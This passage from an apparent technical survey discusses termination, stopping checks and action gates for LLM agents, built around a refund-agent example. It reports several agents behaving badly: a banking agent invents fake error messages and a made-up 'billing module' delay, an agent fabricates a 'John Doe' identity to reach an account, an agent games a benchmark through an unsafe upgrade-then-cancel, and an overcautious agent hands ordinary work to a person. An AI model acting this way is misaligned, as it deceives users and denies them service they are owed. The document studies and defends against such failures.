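Each round passes a smaller n to the next, so the loop ends within n rounds. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends. Real services don't guarantee this, so both calls in the refund loop have a time limit. When n reaches 0, the rule for fix₀ returns the current state, which for the refund agent would be a list of lookups instead of a decision. To end cleanly, the loop needs a branch that returns without starting another round. λ_A represents this branch as a "terminate" tool that leaves the state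 unchanged.

The limit also caps the cost of a run. Qin Liu proves that a run of at most n rounds, with one call per round, costs at most n times the price of its most expensive call, so 20 rounds at one cent per call would cost at most 20 cents. The paper's tests count a model call and a tool call in each round, which doubles the ceiling to 40 cents. One research agent with a limit of 20 rounds made 15 of a possible 40 calls. Because the prompt grows with every round, a developer should base the estimate on the price of the longest prompt.

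Qin Liu also ran an automatic check on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub. In 88, it found no terminate tool and no other way to stop. Another 95 had a step limit but no terminate tool, so those agents would run until the limit cut them off. In 300 more, the framework handles stopping in its own code. The check reads only configuration files, and an earlier version raised false alarms in about 82% of cases because it overlooked limits set elsewhere. Qin Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false alarms.

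### Limits that miss the loop

A limit can exist and still not apply to the loop that needs it. IAL-Scan, the program that Hou and colleagues used in their search for unbounded loops, tests for this without running the agent:

1. It translates the project's code into a list of facts about loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This includes behaviour that a framework adds, such as a workflow that runs a step with no visible function call.
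2. It connects these facts in a graph and finds every path that can return to its own starting point.
3. It keeps the paths that a user's request can reach and that repeat something expensive or make stored data grow.
4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. A cap on an inner agent's turns, for example, doesn't cover an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

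The analysis produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered these to 74, and reviewers confirmed 68. In the other six, a limit, such as a counter outside the loop's body, covered the loop but was hard to trace. Hou and colleagues also reviewed alerts from two simpler LLM-based searches and found seven unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The 68 are therefore a minimum, and the count doesn't measure how often such loops fail to stop in practice.

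Retry loops were the largest group, with 17 of the 68. A guardrail can cause an endless run if a parser or validator keeps rejecting the output and nothing limits the attempts. An NVIDIA example project for a virtual assistant checks whether the model returned text or a tool call. If the model returned neither, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and asks again, with no limit on retries. The refund loop sends a similar message, but the 12-step limit keeps it from running forever.

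A model can also use up its token budget within a single reply. Liu and colleagues tested two DeepSeek V4 models on 200 diagnosis cases, with two questions per case and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Of 1,600 runs, 942 ended without an answer, and only 14 of those contained any visible text. In the rest, the model had used all its tokens on hidden reasoning. The larger model's completed answers were typically about 100 characters, so the answers themselves were not too long for the limit.

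Liu and colleagues then made the models follow a fixed procedure. The model had to compare each possible diagnosis with each piece of evidence, rule out at least half of the diagnoses and write its conclusion on one line. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on one of the questions rose from 0.289 to 0.556, although a higher token limit may explain part of the gain. Qwen3-32B already finished every answer, and the same procedure lowered its score from 0.551 to 0.464. A developer should therefore measure how often a model fails to finish before adding a procedure to fix it.

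For the refund agent, 12 empty replies of 8,192 tokens each would use about 98,000 tokens before the harness escalated the case. The harness should record empty replies separately from wrong ones, because an error message about content can't correct an empty reply.

### Deciding before the evidence is there

Step limits and forced decisions make an agent more likely to stop before its task is complete. For example, an agent that has to submit something at step 10 may approve a refund without having read the policy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes stopping early in its classification of agent failures, along with the opposite failure of repeating steps or continuing after the task is complete.

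Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a check on the decision to stop, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The developer writes a contract for each kind of task, which lists the claims an answer must contain, the calculations the agent may use and the evidence each claim needs. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For the customer who paid 40.00 and has already had 15.00 back, the entry for the amount could be:

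```
claim         amount
value         25.00
evidence      c1, price paid: 40.00
              c1, already refunded: 15.00
calculation   difference
```

Ordinary code then checks the certificate:

1. The certificate must belong to this task and match a fingerprint of the current trace.
2. It must contain every required claim and no forbidden extras.
3. Every cited result must exist, come from a successful call and have passed validation.
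4. The number of results, the entities and the dates must match the contract.
5. The contract must allow the calculation.
6. The code repeats the calculation and must get the same value, within a set tolerance.

If every check passes, the verifier returns COMPLETE. If any fails, it returns CONTINUE with the reasons. The semantic constraint wrongly rejects this refund, but a contract that allows subtraction accepts it. The certificate shows only what the recorded results support, and it depends on the developer having listed the right requirements.

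ECT alone can't guarantee that a run will end. Every failed check or verifier error leads to CONTINUE, so an agent that never produces a valid certificate would never stop. Jason Liu therefore limited each test run to four decisions and three additional tool calls.

The main experiment used 22 invented data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. The agent ran each task six times, three times starting with all the necessary evidence and three times with a gap it could fix. The comparison controller came from an existing agent system. The LLM critic read the whole trace before allowing the agent to stop.

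| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops, starting with a gap | Supported completions, both starting points | Failures to finish with complete evidence | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.09 |
| LLM critic | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.99 |

The zero follows almost directly from the design, since the verifier blocks the kind of stop that the test counts. The more informative result is that ECT did this without losing supported completions, while the LLM critic also stopped many runs that should have finished. On average, ECT used 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

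All 66 runs with complete evidence finished under both ECT and the controller. The totals therefore imply that, of the 66 runs that began with a gap in the evidence, 31 reached a supported answer under ECT and 26 under the controller. The controller gave an unsupported answer in its other 40 runs, while ECT gave no accepted answer in its other 35. The shop would probably prefer ECT's result, but only if its harness then acts on the 35 runs without an accepted answer.

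Coding agents make the same mistake when they edit a program before reading enough of it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, which blocks edits and final submissions until the agent has gathered the relevant evidence. An LLM reads the bug report and lists what the agent should look at, such as every function that calls the one it wants to change. Ordinary code discards any item it can't test, then uses the trace to determine which of the others the agent has looked at. ECLoop never blocks reading or searching, and it always shows the agent what is still missing.

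Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on 500 real software issues with two models, each in two agent programs. The share of issues solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and token use fell by 1.4% to 12.1% because the agents spent less effort on poorly supported edits. On a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5-mini solved 47 without ECLoop and 68 with it. It solved 58 when ECLoop gave running guidance on missing evidence but held nothing back, and 63 when ECLoop applied the holds without the guidance, so enforcement contributed more than guidance.

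ECLoop also has to avoid blocking the agent forever, so it holds back the same edit or submission at most three times, then lets it through and records which conditions the agent hadn't met. In one of the two agent programs, ECLoop led to 101 newly solved issues across both models and 18 new failures. Xu and colleagues say the failures occur when an agent uses up its three holds and then makes a poorly supported change. Failing open like this is reasonable when a person will review the code before release, but the refund harness should fail closed and escalate, because a refund takes effect immediately.

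### When the rules leave no honest answer

Requiring an agent to answer is dangerous when its other rules forbid every truthful answer. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent, based on the older model GPT-4o, that a user threatened with disconnection. The agent replied three times with invented Python error messages that included memory addresses. It resumed normal service when the user offered a one-time password.

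Rodríguez and colleagues then studied this under controlled conditions. They told GPT-4o to help bank customers but blocked the action the customers wanted, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. At each higher level of pressure, they added an instruction or removed information, leaving the agent fewer truthful responses. At the four lowest levels, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns. Instead, it revealed information from its prompt, admitted to being an AI or sent the customer elsewhere.

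At level 5, the agent had no customer data and was not allowed to step out of its role. It began to describe a delayed hand-off to a "billing module" that its prompt didn't mention. It invented obstacles in six of eight 60-turn sessions at levels 5 and 7, beginning between turns 11 and 32. Correct billing data no longer helped once the agent had repeated its story for several turns, although each of those tests was run only once.

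The instructions added at the lower levels also allowed plausible explanations and included hints towards this behaviour. If those instructions stayed in place at higher levels, as the design implies, the inventions were less spontaneous than Rodríguez and colleagues suggest. They tested only one model, in conversations longer than most customers would tolerate.

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with five kinds of bank employee, and at level 5 only the compliance officer invented nothing. Its formal role let it say truthfully, without breaking any rule, that it was not authorised to comment. The researchers propose, but haven't tested, checking before each reply that at least one response satisfies all the rules. If none does, a person or a safe default would take over.

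For the refund agent, this means that in every state s there must be an output y that passes all the checks:

for every s there is a y such that valid(y, s).

An escalation with an amount of zero and an empty evidence list can always be that output, but only if every check accepts it. The validator can't require an escalation to cite an order, because the order service may be down. An LLM judge shouldn't be able to reject an escalation either, since judges often wrongly flag answers that decline to decide. If the harness rejected escalations and asked again, it would push the model towards inventing a reason. Code can catch some invented obstacles. If `reason` cites a payment failure but the trace contains no failed payment call, the validator should replace the text with a standard message.

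### Does an escalation count as a decision?

Escalating or abstaining must arguably count as reaching a decision, because some cases have no right answer yet. One objection is that this makes the rule trivial, since an agent that escalates every case always meets it.

Escalation takes staff time, but it is better than the alternatives because it neither moves money nor rejects a valid claim. If the harness approved refunds by default, a customer could get money by sending messages that made the agent run out of steps. If it denied them by default, customers would lose refunds they were owed when the policy service was overloaded.

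Counting escalations as decisions therefore makes sense if the shop also measures how often they happen and why. To record the reason, the refund agent could cite the failed `get_policy` calls when it escalates, just as ECT's contracts can let an agent abstain by citing lookups that returned no value. The shop should count these escalations separately from those the model left unexplained and those the harness supplied by default. A rise in defaults suggests a technical fault, while a rise in unexplained escalations suggests that the model is escalating cases it could decide.

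An agent can also escalate too early. In an earlier test by Jason Liu, the agent was repeating a call in 36 cases although it still had another way to make progress. The critic from the existing agent system judged it to be stuck in all 36. The refund harness could respond to an early escalation by telling the agent once that the policy service is working again. If the agent escalates again, the harness should accept, so that the agent still has an honest alternative to making a decision.

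The customer doesn't get an answer until a person has reviewed the case. The requirement that someone eventually review it is another liveness property, so the staff's queue needs its own deadline and default action, such as alerting a manager after one working day.

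## Does blocking forbidden actions lead to tasks done safely?

An agent that escalates every case never makes a forbidden payment, but it never refunds a customer either. So the number of forbidden actions a gate stops is a poor measure of its value. The shop also needs to know how often the agent still completes the task.

### Counting safe and unsafe successes

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, give the definitions. For run i of n, let rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Let vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 if it broke none. Then

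success rate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ),

and the unsafe success rate is the difference between the two.

In an invented example, the refund agent handles 100 cases without a gate.

| | Kept to the rules | Broke a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Task not completed | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The success rate is 70%, the safe success rate 45% and the unsafe success rate 25%. An unsafe success might be a correct refund that the agent paid before checking who was asking. A perfect gate would block an action in 37 runs. If the agent then completed the task in a permitted way in k of them, both the success rate and the safe success rate would be (45 + k)%. Safe success cannot fall, but overall success falls unless the agent recovers in at least 25 of the 37 runs. A gate that also blocks permitted actions would reduce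 the 45 safe successes too.

The main experiments use the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and τ²-bench, which score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. A run can therefore get credit for reaching the correct result unsafely. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether the customer had already flown. The run got full credit because the booking was supposed to end up cancelled.

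### Four studies, four answers

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 conversations with two small open models. In two-thirds of them, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that reviewed each proposed action. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four gates, written in ordinary code, that look up the booking in the database. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had an LLM review proposed database changes in three-quarters of 2,160 runs. In He and colleagues' system, Soteria, the agent writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. Code then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan.

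| Study | Models | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4-9B | Safe success of 0% to 2.6% | Safe success of 0% to 5.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Success of 29.6% | Success of 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Success of 61.2% | Success of 71.6% |
| Im | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | Forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs | No significant reduction |
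| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline tasks | Safe success of 52% | Safe success of 88% |

Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o mini test with 15 new random seeds and got almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. They didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 test, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

### Whether the tools already refuse forbidden calls

The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success and the final database is wrong. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Blocking such a call can turn a failure into a success, which is why Reddy and colleagues' gates raised the overall success rate.

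The details fit this explanation. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, a difference that could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 8% without gates. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while each set-up without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate relied on the booking record, so the lie did not affect it.

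The gates varied widely in quality. According to the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 calls blocked by the cancellation gate were wrong, but only two of the 42 blocked by the baggage gate were. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. Yet removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 12 points.

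In the retail tasks, many tools already reject forbidden calls, so a gate mostly repeats their checks. Reddy and colleagues tested retail gates on eight tasks, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests.

Other studies found the same contrast on more tasks. In tests by Im and colleagues, agents without gates made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The team also tested three existing guardrails with four models. The guardrails raised safe success over no guardrail in 7 of 12 airline comparisons but only 1 of 12 retail comparisons. Small differences mean little here because most of these scores come from a single attempt at each task.

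The tools may not be the reason. Im points out that few retail tasks require the agent to refuse anything, so agents have fewer chances to break a rule. Gates would help less in retail under either explanation, and nobody has tested the two by varying the tools while keeping the tasks the same.

### What the check can read

Sah and colleagues report that their verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden calls that gpt-oss-20b proposed in retail tasks. Yet the model's safe success rate on those tasks was 0.6%, up from zero without the verifier. The main problem was invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account.

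The verifier could hardly have stopped this, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Invented identifiers were so common that the 94.1% can't include most of them. The study is weak evidence that blocking fails, because the verifier let through the most common violation. Sah and colleagues propose a check in code that rejects any identifier missing from the earlier tool results, but they haven't tested it.

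Im's gate had the opposite fault and rejected valid requests. To save space, the harness gave the reviewing model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the reviewer rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of confirmation of the status, and the harness ended the conversation. In another run, the reviewer didn't receive the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The share of tool results longer than 800 characters was 59.4% in retail and 27.5% in airline.

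This may explain why GPT-4.1 tended to do worse with gates in retail. When matched runs were compared, the agent was right about whether to change the database only without gates in 17 cases and only with them in 4. The difference wasn't significant after Im corrected for making eight comparisons. Im didn't rerun the tests with the gate repaired, so the size of the fault's effect is unknown.

Both of these checks were LLM judges, while Reddy and colleagues' gates were code with access to the whole record. When He and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same airline and retail tasks, AgentSpec, which applies rules in code, had a higher safe success rate than an LLM judge in NeMo Guardrails in seven of eight comparisons. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4 mini, safe success averaged 48.0% with AgentSpec, 37.6% with the judge and 35.2% with no guardrail. But He and colleagues list only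 the proposed call and the policy as the judge's inputs. A judge that also had the database and the earlier calls might do better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of check from the effect of the evidence it had.

### What happens after a block

Sah and colleagues conclude that their models rarely recover from a rejection. Depending on the set-up, the agent completed 6% to 26% of tasks in which the verifier had rejected something or a tool had returned an error. But the models also rarely succeeded when neither happened, completing only 21.3% of those tasks. They completed 18.7% of tasks with a rejection alone and 7.7% of tasks with both. Rejections may be more common on harder tasks, so these figures don't establish what effect a rejection has, but they don't suggest that it usually makes a run fail.

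Conversations with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those with neither. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", though planning accounts for part of it.

After three rejections in a row, their harness also carried out the agent's last proposal, even though the verifier had rejected it. This mattered little to the results, since it happened in only 28 conversations and counting them all as failures would have removed just one success. In these cases the verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections, so further attempts would probably not have helped. Reddy and colleagues had a similar case, in which the gate kept blocking the agent and it failed the task all five times. For the refund agent, it is better to block the call permanently and alert a person, as *GuardianAgentBench* does.

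Sankar and colleagues tested the wording of the rejection more directly. On τ²-bench, they compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Average success was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Explanations helped four of the five models, but the largest model succeeded less often with them (71.2% compared with 75.9%). Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

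In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question and found a much larger effect. They blocked an action because the situation had changed, then measured how often four small models tried it again when no retry was safe.

| What the agent received after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| A notice that the record had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
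| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A notice that a condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The same, with the failed condition named | 1.6% |

A good message therefore reduces repeated violations, but this experiment didn't measure whether the agents then completed the task. Reddy and colleagues used gates that also gave reasons, and they acknowledge that part of their gain may come from those reasons rather than from the blocks.

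### A plan for what to do instead

When Soteria blocks a call, the agent has more than a message to work from, because it still has a plan of the remaining steps and the conditions for each. He et al. tested Soteria on the airline tasks by adding its parts one at a time. With a checked plan but no blocking, safe success was 50% for GPT-5.4 mini and 38% for Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking raised these rates to 60% and 62%. Gemini's overall success was 62% with and without blocking, so blocking removed the violations without a net loss of successes.

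In retail, most of the benefit must have come from something other than blocking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a safe success rate of 46.5% without a guardrail and 90.4% with Soteria. Only 12.3% of its unguarded runs broke a rule, so blocking could have raised the rate to at most 58.8%, even if every one of those runs had become a safe success. The unguarded agent's main fault was that it was too cautious. In tasks that needed a change, it called the required tool only 57% of the time. In one case it made 11 lookups for a simple exchange and then passed the customer to a person. The plan specified when the agent should act, which a gate can't do.

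Soteria's perfect compliance score is less informative, because He and colleagues scored the runs with the same rules that Soteria enforces. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. In the five repeated airline runs, where they allowed fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8%, and its confidence interval overlapped with AgentSpec's. Soteria also cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per airline task as running without a guardrail, depending on the model. He and colleagues didn't test Soteria's blocking without its plans, so the experiments don't show how much the plans help an agent recover from a block.

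### Blocking actions that are stale but harmless

A gate can also lower safe success by being too cautious about changes. Suppose a staff member adds a note to order A17 while the agent is preparing a full refund. The agent's copy of the order is now out of date, but the refund is still correct. If the staff member had instead refunded 15.00, the full refund would be wrong.

Zheng and colleagues tested three guards on both kinds of change, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting access. A script proposed the correct action each time, and another program changed the database just before the action took effect.

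| Guard | When it blocks the action | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the guards allowed an unsafe action in these tests, while acting without a guard was unsafe in 45.5% of them. A program that checked the conditions and then made the change as a separate step did no better than having no guard, because the other program made its change between the two steps. The refund gate should therefore check the limit and record the pending refund in a single database transaction.

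The condition guard catches only the hazards that its list covers. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards that weren't covered, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three of them, because those three changed the record itself.

Version checks can fail if they rely on the model to report which version it read. In tests with proposals from three small models, relying on the model's version number led to unsafe changes in 4.9% of cases, compared with none when the harness kept the number. The tests used scripted changes to infrastructure, so they don't show how often outdated information affects a customer-service agent.

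### Who counts the violations

The safe success rate also depends on how researchers detect violations. Im had two people label 120 runs and compared their labels with those of automatic evaluators. The two people found 11 runs with a forbidden change to the database and 55 fully correct runs.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Correct runs it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's check of the final database | 0 | 9 |
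| Code that compares whether a change was due with whether one happened | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 0 | 40 |

Anyone relying on the GPT-4.1 mini judge would have found almost no unsafe successes and concluded that a gate had little to prevent. The judge's consistency didn't make it reliable, since it repeated its own verdict in 98.2% of all runs but agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%. The simple code also misses problems, because it can't check whether a change had the right content. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which people found something wrong with the decision to change the database.

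### Separating the explanations

How model strength affects the results of blocking is still mostly conjecture. Sah and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would recover differently from a block. Reddy and colleagues' gates helped GPT-4o mini by 12.4 points and the much stronger GPT-5.2 by a similar 10.4. In He and colleagues' airline tests, AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4 mini's safe success by 16 points and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 4. No study varied only the model's ability.

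A better experiment would start at the moment of the block. Most of these studies run each task from the beginning under every condition, so the conversations have often diverged before the gate does anything. Researchers could instead save the state of the conversation and the database whenever an agent proposes a forbidden call, then continue from that point in several ways:

- The call goes through.
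- The agent receives a bare refusal.
- The refusal names the broken rule and gives the current record.
- The refusal also comes with a checked plan for the remaining steps.

Continuing each saved case with both weak and strong models would measure how well each model recovers from the same position. Researchers should also save a sample of permitted calls and have both a judge and code review them, with the same access to the database and the trace. This would measure how often each kind of check blocks an action it should allow.

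Testing the role of the tools requires complete runs. Researchers could add the missing checks to the airline tools and remove the existing ones from the retail tools. If gates then helped in retail, the tools would explain the contrast. Otherwise, the explanation would lie in the tasks. Another condition, which Reddy and colleagues haven't tried, should state the gated rules prominently in the prompt but use no gate. The tasks should be new to the people who wrote the rules, and reviewers who don't know which condition a run came from should check a sample of the results for violations.

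## What can be verified before deployment

Some of the gates in these experiments did harm because they were faulty. One had a bug that blocked corrected requests, and another read only the first 800 characters of each message. Developers could find such faults before release, which is the main argument for verifying as much as possible in advance. A runtime check exposes a fault only when a run reaches it, and by then a customer may have lost a refund. Analysis before release can also cover paths that no run has taken, and it adds no delay for customers.

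Others argue that the inputs that matter arrive only after release. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a sample of behaviour can stand for the whole and that the system doesn't change after the test. Agents weaken all eight because they choose their own sources, act through tools and may keep a memory between runs. Test results can therefore be accurate without supporting a conclusion about the agent in use. Richard and colleagues think evidence can still support narrower claims, such as one about a limited task or a rule that code enforces during the run. They expect some of the remaining evidence to come only from use.

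The two views mostly concern different parts of the agent. The harness, the validator and the gate are ordinary programs, so a developer can inspect them and sometimes prove that they work for every input. The developer can only sample the model's choices. A release procedure for the refund agent could have six stages, which treat the three constraints as follows.

| Stage | The output fits the schema | The amount matches a tool result | One decision within 12 steps |
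|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the code and workflow | Every route to the customer passes through the validator. | Every route to `issue_refund` passes through the gate. | The step limit covers the whole loop, and every branch ends in a decision. |
| Prove or test each rule | The validator rejects `explanation` and accepts `reason`. | The gate never lets refunds exceed the price. | The harness escalates even if the model never decides. |
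| Replay recorded runs | The shop counts the past outputs that the validator would reject. | The shop looks for correct refunds that the rule would block. | The shop counts the past cases that needed more than 12 steps. |
| Simulate customers and faults | A reply stops in the middle of an object. | A customer misstates the price. | The policy service stays busy. |
| Probe the sandbox | A script tries to submit a second output file. | A script tries to change the log of tool results. | A script tries to keep running after the time limit. |
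| Choose what stays on | The validator checks every output. | The gate checks every payment. | The step limit and the default decision apply to every case. |

### Inspecting the code and the workflow

Many frameworks represent an agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program that extracts this graph from code written for four common frameworks. Without running the agent, it checks that:

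- a path leads from the start to every exit;
- from every node that a run can reach, some path leads to an exit;
- no node except an exit is a dead end;
- every move out of a routing node depends on a condition;
- the graph contains an approval step;
- every tool node names its tools.

In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests with urgent emails would never reveal the fault. Agentproof finds it and reports the path to the dead end.

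A stricter version of the approval check requires every path to a sensitive tool to include human approval. The program removes all approval nodes and searches again from the start. If it can still reach the tool, some path bypasses approval. The shop could remove the refund gate and search the same way to find any route to `issue_refund` that bypasses it, such as an old retry function.

Agentproof compiles each rule about the order of steps into an automaton and searches every reachable combination of a graph node and an automaton state. A 12-node graph and a two-state rule have at most 24 combinations. In one workflow, the search found a missing human review that ten random runs had not exposed.

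These results apply to the graph, in which any permitted move can happen. The refund agent's model can call any of its three tools at any time, so the search would correctly report that a refund can come before a lookup. Only the gate prevents this. The exit checks also pass a loop with no step limit, because a path to the exit exists even if the model never takes it. The shop therefore needs a separate check, such as IAL-Scan, that a limit covers the loop.

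Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves and seeded with faults. It found structural faults in five and a missing approval step in ten, although some of those ten arguably didn't need one. Because the workflows were seeded with faults, these figures don't show how common such faults are in real agents. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes. In the LangGraph framework, Agentproof identifies an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would wrongly classify a step called `manager_review` as a model call.

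### Proving and testing each rule

Even if every payment passes through the gate, the gate's code may be wrong. A proof can rule out some errors for every possible input. The usual form is a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true when program C starts, Q is true when it finishes. For the core of the refund gate, the triple could be:

```
P:  paid >= 0  and  0 <= share <= 1
C:  allow = (0 < amount <= paid * share - refunded)
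Q:  if allow is true, then refunded + amount <= paid
```

If `allow` is true, refunded + amount ≤ paid × share. Since `share` is at most 1 and `paid` isn't negative, paid × share ≤ paid, so Q holds for any amount the model proposes. This proof depends on P, so the harness has to test P while it runs. If someone enters the share as 100, meaning 100%, the gate would allow a refund of 4,000.00 on the headphones.

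Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, automated this kind of proof:

1. From a written safety request, an LLM writes a policy function in Python and a list of conditions that the function must meet.
2. Another step looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
3. An LLM writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
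4. Nagini, a program verifier, tries to prove the Hoare triple. If it fails, its error message guides the next revision.
5. While the agent runs, an LLM extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the function decides whether to allow the action.

On a benchmark of attacks, an average of 50% to 64% of attempts succeeded against four undefended models, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. An LLM judge given the same information also stopped every attack, but agents with VeriGuard completed 13 to 23 percentage points more tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much the proofs contributed to these results. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step.

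The proof covers the policy function but not the LLM that supplies its arguments. On a web-browsing benchmark, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1% of the forbidden actions, and 8.7% of its refusals were wrong. The refund gate avoids errors from LLM-supplied arguments by reading the price directly from the database. LEANGUARD's proof, by Sankar and colleagues, goes further, covering every possible history of calls.

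The shop can test the rest of the harness by replacing the model with a script that returns an empty reply 12 times, submits two decisions, or cites a call that never happened. These tests take little compute, give the same result every time, and cover failures that a real model might produce only once in thousands of runs.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A proof that code follows a rule is of little use if the rule misstates the policy. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call writing the rules the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

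GPT-4o dates from 2024, and planning problems differ from refund rules, so these figures are not an estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate the shop's policy. Dantas and colleagues also rated the certainty of the field's nine main claims on a scale from very low to high. They rated seven very low and two moderate, mostly because each claim rested on one or two studies in a narrow area. One person selected the studies for the survey, and a later repeat of the search found ten earlier papers that all three reviewers thought belonged in it.

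Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a model with 26 billion parameters to turn the written policies of τ²-bench into rules for a gate on tool calls. Ordinary code then compared each candidate rule with the tool definitions, and repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 airline candidates and 13% of the 53 retail candidates. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before read-only actions such as checking a flight's status. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidates still relied on an argument that the tool didn't have.

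With the corrected rules, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the agent also attempted about a third as many changes (116, down from 353), so the drop there partly reflects a less active agent.

A similar mistake in the refund agent would be a rule that requires an order lookup before any tool call, including `get_order`. The agent could never start, and the harness would escalate every case. The semantic constraint would still hold in every run, because an escalation has an amount of zero, so the only sign of the mistake would be a sudden rise in escalations.

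Code that compares rules with tool definitions can't detect a rule that works as written but misstates the policy. To catch such errors, someone who knows the shop's policy should write test cases for each rule, such as one for the customer with 25.00 left to claim. They should write the cases before seeing the code, or they may repeat its assumptions.

### Replaying recorded runs

Recorded runs contain situations that a rule's writer didn't think of. The shop can test a new rule on them without calling a model or sending any money. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses one checker to block live calls and to score recorded runs, so the rule that passes this test is the same one that goes into service.

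Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded runs from two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and STAC. Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

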